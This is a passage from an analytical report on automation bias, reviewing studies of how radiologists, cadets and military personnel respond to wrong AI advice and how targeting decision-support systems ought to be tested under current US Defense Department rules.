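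Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some people may stop searching too early or press "nothing there" out of habit, but Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that the main cause is drifting attention. The remedy depends on the cause. An "undo" button could help an operator who pressed the wrong key out of habit, but not one who never looked at the target.

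### When most alerts are false

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest tended to respond to all of the alarms or none. In a separate 1995 experiment, Getty and colleagues found that people took longer to respond to warnings when fewer of them were true.

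On our road, an operator who followed the majority would check about 90 of the 585 alerts. An operator who chose them at random would find about 14 of the 90 launchers the classifier had flagged. A real operator would probably choose the more plausible alerts and do better, but a trial in which half the alerts are right would not reveal the problem.

Frequent false alarms do not always have this effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 real alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded late. The controllers could see the aircraft and had often acted before the alert came. Operators who can see the evidence for themselves may therefore tolerate false alarms better than those who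 have only the alert.

#### Compliance and reliance

False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because they make an alert less informative, and misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they make silence less informative. In driving, compliance and reliance can be quite separate.

| | Share of alerts that are right | Launchers among vehicles without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 15% | 1 in 942 |
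| False-alarm rate doubled to 10% | 8% | 1 in 892 |
| Hit rate cut to 80% | 14% | 1 in 471 |

Doubling the false alarms nearly halves the probability that a flagged vehicle is a target, but hardly changes the probability that an unflagged vehicle is one. Doubling the misses nearly doubles the second probability and hardly changes the first. An operator who understood this would treat alerts more sceptically when false alarms doubled, and check more of the unflagged vehicles when misses doubled.

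People only partly follow this pattern. The drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens described earlier broadly fitted it, but Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while an aid prone to misses reduced only reliance. One possible reason is that people easily notice false alarms and conclude that the whole machine is poor, but often don't notice misses.

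Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, used a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision warning. False alarms and misses led to different behaviour, and participants who had driven farm vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms than those who had not. A military service that tests a warning system on novices could therefore overestimate how readily its experienced operators will respond.

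These results are another reason to report operators' responses to alerts separately from their responses when there is no alert. If a developer lowers the alert threshold to catch more launchers, the extra false alarms could also make operators less willing to trust the absence of an alert. They could then spend more time searching unflagged vehicles even though the classifier is missing fewer launchers.

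### When the machine works steadily

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people without pilot training fly a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and monitor an automatic system that detected and corrected engine faults. When the system failed to correct a fault, the person had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the other. People noticed about 33% of the failures when reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied.

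Researchers call this lapse in monitoring complacency, though someone with three tasks has good reason to look less often at the one that seems to be going well. In a second experiment, people who had only the monitoring task detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. A trial in which operators only check labels could therefore miss the effect.

A brief test could also miss how much operators' monitoring declines. In the first experiment, the difference appeared within about 20 minutes, and later work found that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with a system. A classifier that has been right all week in good weather may be most dangerous on the first foggy morning, because its operators have had no recent reason to check it closely.

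### Radiologists reading with AI

Breast screening is the closest well-measured parallel. Radiologists look for rare targets in large numbers of images, and software marks suspicious areas for them.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they were told was an AI system. The researchers wrote the system's suggestions, each a category on the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The results appear in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

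| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong, but almost none when it was right. In a test without wrong advice, the three groups would have scored about the same. The figures don't include readings done without the advice, so they cannot show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

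AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small, more recent study in which Chen and colleagues had 10 readers examine the same cases first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. The tool's false marks did no similar harm. On the 14 healthy cases it had marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

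The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in a clinic. If readers noticed this, they should have become more suspicious of the AI, so each error might do more harm in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. The researchers call this a pilot study, and ten readers are too few to establish the size of the effect.

Readers also reject correct advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the software read each case first and a person read it second. The second readers missed 45 cancers. The software had also missed 32 of these, but it had correctly marked the other 13, and the readers dismissed those marks.

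#### The MASAI trial

Those experiments deliberately concentrate on errors, whereas MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested the overall effect of adding AI to a working screening service. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

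*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening met the standard of being no more than 20% worse, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

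These results are compatible with the worrying ones from Dratsch and Chen, because software that is usually right can help in enough cases to outweigh serious harm in the few where it is wrong. MASAI compared two complete ways of screening, so it does not show how often a missing mark misled a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has demonstrated an increase in cancer detection.

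Several differences limit what a military service can learn from this. An enemy can study a classifier and produce many of the cases in which it fails, a problem that cancer screening does not face. A false positive in targeting can lead directly to a strike, rather than to more tests as in screening. Hospitals also learn about many of their misses within two years, but a service may never find out what was in a vehicle it destroyed. MASAI is still a useful model for testing because it used real prevalence, ordinary workloads and an outcome that did not depend on the machine.

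### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but killed no one.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the first incident found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The system also sent the aircraft a friend-or-foe query and received no valid reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery was working alone without its full communications equipment, so its crew had little other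 information.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had emphasised generic threats over recognising false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) explained why such a rare combination was likely to occur. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 batteries. This gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The task force concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, suited these conditions poorly, and it recommended giving operators more control.

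John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the incidents for the Army, goes further in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blames developers for automating the system without thinking enough about what its crews would still have to do, and the Army for not giving crews the expertise to supervise it. He argues that a crew that mostly watches the machine and practises set drills will struggle to recognise when to overrule it. If he is right, giving operators more control would achieve little without better training.

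Each failure made the others more dangerous, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The crew's trust would have been harmless if the label had been correct, and a more sceptical crew might have waited. A classifier test, a written exam and a drill against incoming missiles could each have gone well without revealing the danger. The relevant test would have been a long exercise with many friendly aircraft, very few missiles and an occasional wrong label.

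### How many machine errors to include

If a classifier's advice is wrong 5% of the time and testers want to see how each operator handles 20 wrong recommendations, they need 400 cases per operator. At three minutes each, that is 20 hours of checking, or more than two 12-hour shifts if operators spend 70% of their time checking cases.

Testers can shorten this by including more errors, but even a perfectly rational operator would then behave differently. If all errors are equally bad, such an operator should accept

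share of wrong advice accepted = Φ(ln(odds that advice is right) / d′ − d′/2),

where d′ now measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. The table uses a d′ of 1.5.

| Advice that is wrong | Cases needed for 20 wrong items | Checking time | Wrong advice an ideal operator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 2 hours | 23% |
| 20% | 100 | 5 hours | 57% |
| 5% | 400 | 20 hours | 89% |
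| 1% | 2,000 | 100 hours | 99% |

The same operator would look vigilant in a balanced test and almost useless in service. If accepting wrong advice is treated as ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, the share of wrong advice accepted falls to 9% when 20% of the advice is wrong and 37% when 5% is, but a large gap remains. Real operators adjust less than ideal ones, so the change may be smaller in practice, but it should be in the same direction. A test with extra errors will therefore tend to make operators look better than they would be in service.

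The overall error rate also does not show which kind of error is rare. The original classifier misclassifies about 5% of vehicles on our road. An operator would encounter 20 false alerts in about 24 alerts, but would have to look at about 18,800 unflagged vehicles to encounter 20 missed launchers. At four seconds per vehicle, that would take about 21 hours.

#### Long sessions

Testing at the machine's real error rate gives the most believable result. Testers can keep sessions short by spreading the errors over more people, for instance 40 operators who each see two wrong recommendations in 40 cases. However, two hours with an unfamiliar machine does not build the trust that develops over weeks of use, so operators should first work with it at its normal reliability for as long as the schedule allows.

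Sanchez found that people trusted the system less and thought it less reliable when its errors were more recent. A comparison of two displays will therefore be unfair if one display's errors come early in the session and the other's come late. The first error an operator notices is probably the most informative, because afterwards the operator has a new reason to be careful.

#### Planted errors

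A shorter session with extra errors works better for comparing two displays than for predicting how many wrong labels operators will approve in service. If operators accept 40% of wrong labels with one display and 60% with another at the same error rate, the first display is probably better, but neither figure can be used directly in a safety case. Testers could test a smaller group at the real error rate to see how much the extra errors change the results.

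Briefings should not misstate the machine's error rate, because operators will rely on them in part to decide how far to trust the machine. If operators are told that 5% of the advice is wrong but then see that 20% is, some will believe the briefing and others what they observe, and the average across operators will describe neither group.

#### Inserted images

Airports continue to test screeners after training with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener spots it, the system immediately identifies it as a test. Managers track each screener's results, and screeners who fall below a standard must take further training. A targeting system could insert an artificial launcher in the same way. To test for automation bias, it would also have to withhold the alert from some inserted launchers and put false alerts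 on some ordinary vehicles.

Such images may improve performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the real searches. In one condition, the researchers mixed 50 extra searches containing a T with 250 real ones and gave feedback after each extra one. With these extra searches, students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later version with eye tracking, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%.

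The benefit was limited to the kind of target added. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every extra target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. The eye tracking suggested that the extra targets led students to look first at similar shapes rather than search more of the display. A service that inserted only launchers in open ground might therefore improve its operators' scores without helping them find launchers under netting.

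Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in an earlier series of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

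In a live targeting system, unlike at an airport, inserted images could also lead someone further along the chain to act on a launcher that doesn't exist, or an operator to dismiss a real one as a test. Evans and colleagues had to give each planted mammogram a fictitious identity and keep it out of official reports. Replaying recorded shifts in an exercise avoids most of this danger, but operators then know that nothing they approve will be struck.

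Operators who pass a test with many inserted images of launchers may do worse once the insertions stop. Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggested that inserted images help mainly by making targets seem more common, with or without feedback. In their first experiment, the extra searches raised the share of searches containing a target from 10% to 25%. If a system is approved using a test with inserted images, the service should either keep inserting them at the same rate or repeat the test without them.

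## Choosing participants and scenarios: what studies of soldiers show

Most of the experiments described so far tested students, hospital staff or online volunteers, and trained soldiers may use a machine's advice differently. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were the least swayed by wrong advice. But targeting analysts probably learn about fewer of their mistakes than radiologists do, so their experience may protect them less. Only studies of military personnel can show how much it protects them.

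### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

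Each person judged five practice aircraft with feedback, then ten more under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers counted errors only for the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, and only when the advice came from the AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
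|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of all analysed trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, share of all analysed trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
| "Rejected" correct advice, share of trials with correct advice | about 89% | about 90% |

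The 3.9% and 9.0% understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The third row comes from the researchers' statistical model, which covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and sex. These rates still include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so had no right answer to give up. If people were as accurate in the timed trials as in practice, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up about 10% of the time and members of the public about 35%.

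The last row is based on half the advice being correct, as the design implies, and its figure looks far too high. Cadets identified most aircraft correctly by themselves, so they can't have disagreed with 89% of the correct advice. The researchers probably defined following advice as switching to it. A cadet who gave the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The 44.4% and 45.1% are therefore very weak evidence about algorithm aversion, as is the finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

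Calling any refusal of the advice a mistake is also hard to justify here. Advice that is right half the time on a choice between two answers is no more accurate than a coin toss, so a participant who had known this would have ignored all of it.

The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The public's 52% in practice was barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five aircraft are too few to measure skill well. Guessing alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, close to the public's 25. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped but say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the public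 did, but knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

The study also varied what it called confidence, which was a description of the adviser's past testing rather than a confidence displayed for one aircraft. The "high-confidence" adviser was described as having undergone extensive testing and training for these conditions, and the "low-confidence" adviser as still in testing. Cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from the high-confidence adviser and 4.6% from the low-confidence one. The public switched after 11.7% and 11.4%. Paying attention to a system's test history is sensible, although in this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more accurate. The experiment did not test whether cadets would respond equally well to "82%" displayed beside a vehicle.

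Finally, the experiment could not measure omissions, in which a person misses a target because the system gave no advice. Participants could revise their answers only when advice arrived.

### Israeli personnel and strikes with no stated answer

The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

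Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

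These results concern errors only if at least one proposed strike had a correct answer. The abstract, Shereshevsky's summary and the project's page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, do not mention one. They describe a comparison of how people respond to the same kind of intelligence from two sources. The study therefore appears to have measured willingness to approve strikes without counting wrong approvals.

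A study can therefore find "no automation bias" even if participants approve many of the software's mistakes. Suppose personnel approve 60% of wrong targets from human analysts and 50% of wrong targets from the software. The comparison would show aversion to the software, even though half its mistakes would still lead to a strike. In signal detection terms, the experiments show that the source of a recommendation moved the response criterion (how readily participants approved it), but they cannot show whether participants could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

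The same problem affects the result about detail. The extra approvals were an improvement if the software's targets were sound, but if they were not, the detail made people more willing to approve mistakes. A commenter on Schneier's post who had evidently read the paper reports that the second experiment showed three pieces of source data for each strike. The commenter also says that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, a service that recruits its test participants from one unit could get an approval rate that reflects the unit's attitudes as much as the display.

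### Australian cadets, rifles and cameras

An Australian project did define correct answers. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had 81 trainee officers act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. In video clips of about 20 seconds, an unknown person appeared near the team with a rifle, handgun, camera or phone. Each trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip finish. Shooting was correct if the person produced a weapon, and holding fire was correct otherwise.

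Some clips had labels that imitated those of a commercial vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference for the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it, then tested 27 more cadets. The labels again made no significant difference.

With the clear footage, ignoring the labels was a sensible strategy. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that the briefing had warned cadets that labels could be wrong, and suggest that people tend to trust their own eyes over a new technology.

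The blurred round was too small to rule out an important effect of the labels on accuracy. In the published breakdown, cadets were right in 72% of clips with wrong labels, 69% with correct labels and 67% with no labels. If the clips were evenly divided, each percentage is based on about 108 decisions, and the study could have missed a change of ten percentage points in either direction. In one comparison from the researchers' model, accuracy was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that difference was not statistically reliable.

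The more worrying result concerns the object a person held rather than the labels. When a person in military clothing had a wrong label, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held a camera. In the blurred footage, these fell to 87% and 20%. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers do meet unfamiliar objects.

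Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that in the clear clips cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. This is hard to reconcile with the camera result. The two would be consistent if 96.1% were the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and the chart that gives this figure does group the results by what participants decided. On this reading, cadets shot nearly everyone who had a weapon, but also about 40% of the harmless people in the clear clips and about half in the blurred ones.

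This would be the same mistake as confusing a hit rate with a predictive value. Anyone who commissions a study should ask how many armed and how many harmless people appeared, and how many of each the participants shot.

Most cadets also said they had made the right decision even when they had not, and they were more confident with the blurred footage, so asking operators how well they did would not have revealed the problem.

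### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets are years away from approving target lists. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers, who are more senior, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system used in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the system's accuracy, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. This kind of survey, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature contributes to the rating.

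On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, lowering it to 0.47 at the highest number of deaths. International regulation raised trust, while adoption by China or Russia made no clear difference.

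These officers evidently don't accept every system they are offered. But the survey asked their opinion of a described system and gave them no recommendation to check, so there are no errors to count. Lushenko also notes that the survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

One officer wrote that strike systems without an accountable human should have "precision above 95 percent accuracy". This could mean overall accuracy or the share of alerts that are correct. When targets are rare, a system can be more than 95 percent accurate overall even if most of its alerts are false.

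Stated trust did not predict behaviour well in the West Point study either. Cadets worried more than the public about the dangers of AI and were less likely to think it more accurate than people, but general beliefs about AI did not predict who followed its wrong advice. Trust surveys are more useful for learning what officers want to know about a system than for predicting how they will use it.

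### Lavender and the disputed 20 seconds

Reports from real operations seem to contradict the experiments. The best-known reports concern Lavender, an Israeli system. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, recounted in Responsible Statecraft, Lavender gave every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) repeats the report that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that, according to +972 Magazine, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", although the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

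The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. In a statement quoted by Today in the Markets, they described the system as a database that analysts used to verify targets already identified, and said their procedures require an individual assessment of each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept.

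The IDF acknowledges that the system existed and that analysts used it. Whether it generated targets, how long reviewers took and how often it was wrong are still disputed. Even a confirmed figure of 20 seconds would not show whether reviewers deferred to the machine, because it might be the whole review or only the last step of a longer one. One person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and 1,850 hours at three minutes each. To identify automation bias, a researcher would also need to know how often reviewers rejected incorrect names and how often they rejected correct ones.

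Commanders' policies may also affect how reviewers decide. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation, said soldiers had testified that the accepted toll was about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, the NZ Herald reported. A former IDF legal adviser said that in 2014 it was one civilian for a high-level militant. The IDF says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. If commanders did set both the acceptable score and the acceptable number of deaths, a reviewer who approved a name in seconds may have been following instructions. An experiment on individual judgment would not detect this, and better operator training would not correct it.

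### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that nobody had linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The imagery they used was reportedly seven years old.

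The outdated entry is the best-supported part of the explanation, although it too comes from press accounts of the investigation. Maven's role is much less certain. Nobody has published what it recommended for this building or what the reviewers saw, so outsiders cannot check the officials' claim that some staff relied on it too much. It is also unclear whether the command did the optional vetting of its intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to Keating, Bloomberg later reported that Palantir had changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

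A more sceptical reviewer might not have prevented the strike. Even if the reviewer had spent an hour comparing the building with the database entry and the old photograph, all three would have matched. None of them was independent evidence of what the building had become. The 2019 note did provide that evidence, but it was in another system.

The experiments in this section do not include this kind of failure. The West Point cadets could find the answer in the picture, and the Australian cadets could at least look for a weapon. A test based on Minab would give operators a recommendation that fits everything on the main screen but is wrong because the file is out of date. The newer information would be available elsewhere, and finding it would take a realistic amount of time. Testers would record whether operators checked the date of the image and whether they looked further.

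### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating's account, that belief came from an "entirely false" intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

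Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but the public account does not show how the analyst used AI or how the error was found. The software could have invented the cargo, or the analyst could have given it bad information or misread a correct answer. The account also depends on CNN's sources, and the remark about a war is one person's judgment.

The way the error spread matters for test design, whatever its origin. Officers later in the chain may have seen only an intelligence report with a human author. People who are wary of AI advice can't apply that caution to a report if they don't know AI helped write it. Participants in the Israeli experiments were told whether a recommendation came from people or from software, and the aversion found there may disappear when the software's work is presented as an analyst's. A study could test this by giving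 officers the same false report, marked as AI-assisted for only some of them, and counting how many in each group ask for the original source.

### Why the experiments and reports can differ

The experiments do not refute the reports of deference, and the reports do not show that the experiments were wrong. They describe different situations.

| Study | Participants | Correct answer? | What it measured |
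|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 civilians | Yes | Switching to an adviser's answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | None mentioned | Willingness to approve strikes |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Yes | Shooting or holding fire |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | No | Stated trust |

In the first and third studies, participants used the advice for minutes, handled ten or twelve cases and had no other task to do at the same time. Someone who has approved thousands of names with the same system over several weeks has had time to become complacent. Shereshevsky separates his experimental result from a concern about scale, giving the example of a traditional process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Officers could be wary of the first AI recommendation they see but much less careful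 by the fiftieth that day.

The West Point result is a reason to expect that some military groups follow wrong advice less often than inexperienced civilians. The Israeli result is a reason to measure unwarranted rejection of advice as well as unwarranted acceptance. It is too early to conclude from these studies that soldiers resist automation bias or are averse to AI, and neither study provides an error rate for a targeting cell.

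### Whom to test, and on what

*Participants.* The main test should use people who will do the job, at the step in the decision process where they will do it. "Military personnel" is too broad a description, since of the first 54 Australian cadets, 45 had never operated a remote weapon and 51 had no combat experience. Reports should therefore give participants' time in the role and on the system. They should also give the share of invited people who took part, which was 45% at West Point, because volunteers may differ from those who did not respond.

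Trained analysts are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. So cadets or students can reasonably take part in early comparisons of displays. To check whether these novices are suitable substitutes, testers can give two displays to both them and a smaller group of analysts. If both groups do better with the same display, and by a similar margin, novices can probably help to choose between further versions. Even then, testers should not use novices' error rates to predict those of analysts.

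Scenarios need an answer that testers can establish without the machine and that participants could discover from the evidence they have. A few deliberately insoluble cases are also useful, provided that asking for more information or refusing to decide counts as a correct response. The set should include old database entries and unfamiliar objects as well as blurred images. Operators should also have their usual options. For example, a gunner should be able to ask a colleague what a person is holding, not just shoot or wait for the clip to end.

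These features of the work matter more than visual detail. A careful copy of the real screen is useful, but researchers will learn little from it if participants see only a few cases and cannot check them.

*Consequences.* Participants could be more careless in an experiment than on duty because nobody will die if they make a mistake, or more careful because researchers are watching. The West Point cadets received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey, however well they did. Testers can make decisions matter more to participants by requiring them to justify some of their choices afterwards to an officer whose opinion they value. Testers should use the service's own rules when telling participants how bad each kind of error is.

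*Team structure.* Several people examined the building in Minab, and others acted on an analyst's report about the ship. Researchers who test one person at a time cannot learn whether a second reviewer catches what the first missed. If three reviewers each catch half of all wrong targets and their errors are independent, one wrong target in eight gets past them, but as many as one in two could get through if all three look at the same old photograph.

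To find out which is closer to the truth, testers can introduce an error at the start of the chain and record who notices it, what evidence they use and whether anyone acts on their warning. The team should keep its usual ranks, because a junior analyst may see a mistake and not say so. When whole teams are tested, the number of teams matters more than the number of people. Forty teams of four include 160 participants but supply only 40 independent results per scenario on whether a wrong target reaches approval.

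## What current rules and test guidance require

A military service that ran the studies described so far would know how often its operators approve wrong targets. US rules require some evidence about operators before a system enters use, but leave most of the details to testers. Which rules apply depends partly on whether the software counts as part of a weapon.

Pentagon directives set policy, instructions and manuals state what is required, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. Guidebook passages about operators are therefore only advice, which a program manager short of time can skip.

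### Does the autonomous weapons directive cover decision support?

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include those that identify possible targets, cue them to the operator and rank them.

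That describes the launcher classifier well if it is part of an armed drone. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. If the same classifier runs on an analyst's workstation and adds vehicles to a database, the Pentagon could argue that the directive does not apply, even if another unit later strikes targets from that database. It is unclear whether the directive covers Maven, which is map software that also helps users match weapons to targets.

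Where the directive applies, the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". The military departments must certify that operators have been trained to use appropriate judgment, and must review that training periodically. The directive also lists human error, faulty human-machine interaction and decoys among the causes of system failure. So if an operator accepts a wrong label and a lorry is destroyed, the service should treat this as a possible failure of the system, not only of the operator.

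The directive does not define "readily understandable", so one program might demonstrate it by testing operators' comprehension and another by asking a few operators whether the screen seemed clear.

Some autonomous weapons face a stricter requirement. Before they enter use, three senior officials must verify that the interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some operator-supervised defences against missile attack, which could include a system like Patriot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

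Semi-autonomous weapons are presumably exempt because a person chooses each target, so less can go wrong. That is reasonable if the person catches the machine's mistakes, but the exemption removes the only review that would require a demonstration that they do. The launcher classifier must still go through realistic testing under the directive's general rules, but no senior official has to confirm that its operators can exercise judgment.

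The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it sets no thresholds itself. This wording concerns the performance of the autonomy, not the performance of an operator working with it.

The 2023 directive may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and planners need to check which version is in force.

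### What operational testers must evaluate

Decision support falls more clearly under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Operational testing means trying a system under realistic conditions to see whether typical military users can do their jobs with it. The manual covers any software that uses AI and is acquired through the Pentagon's formal acquisition system, whether or not it is a weapon.

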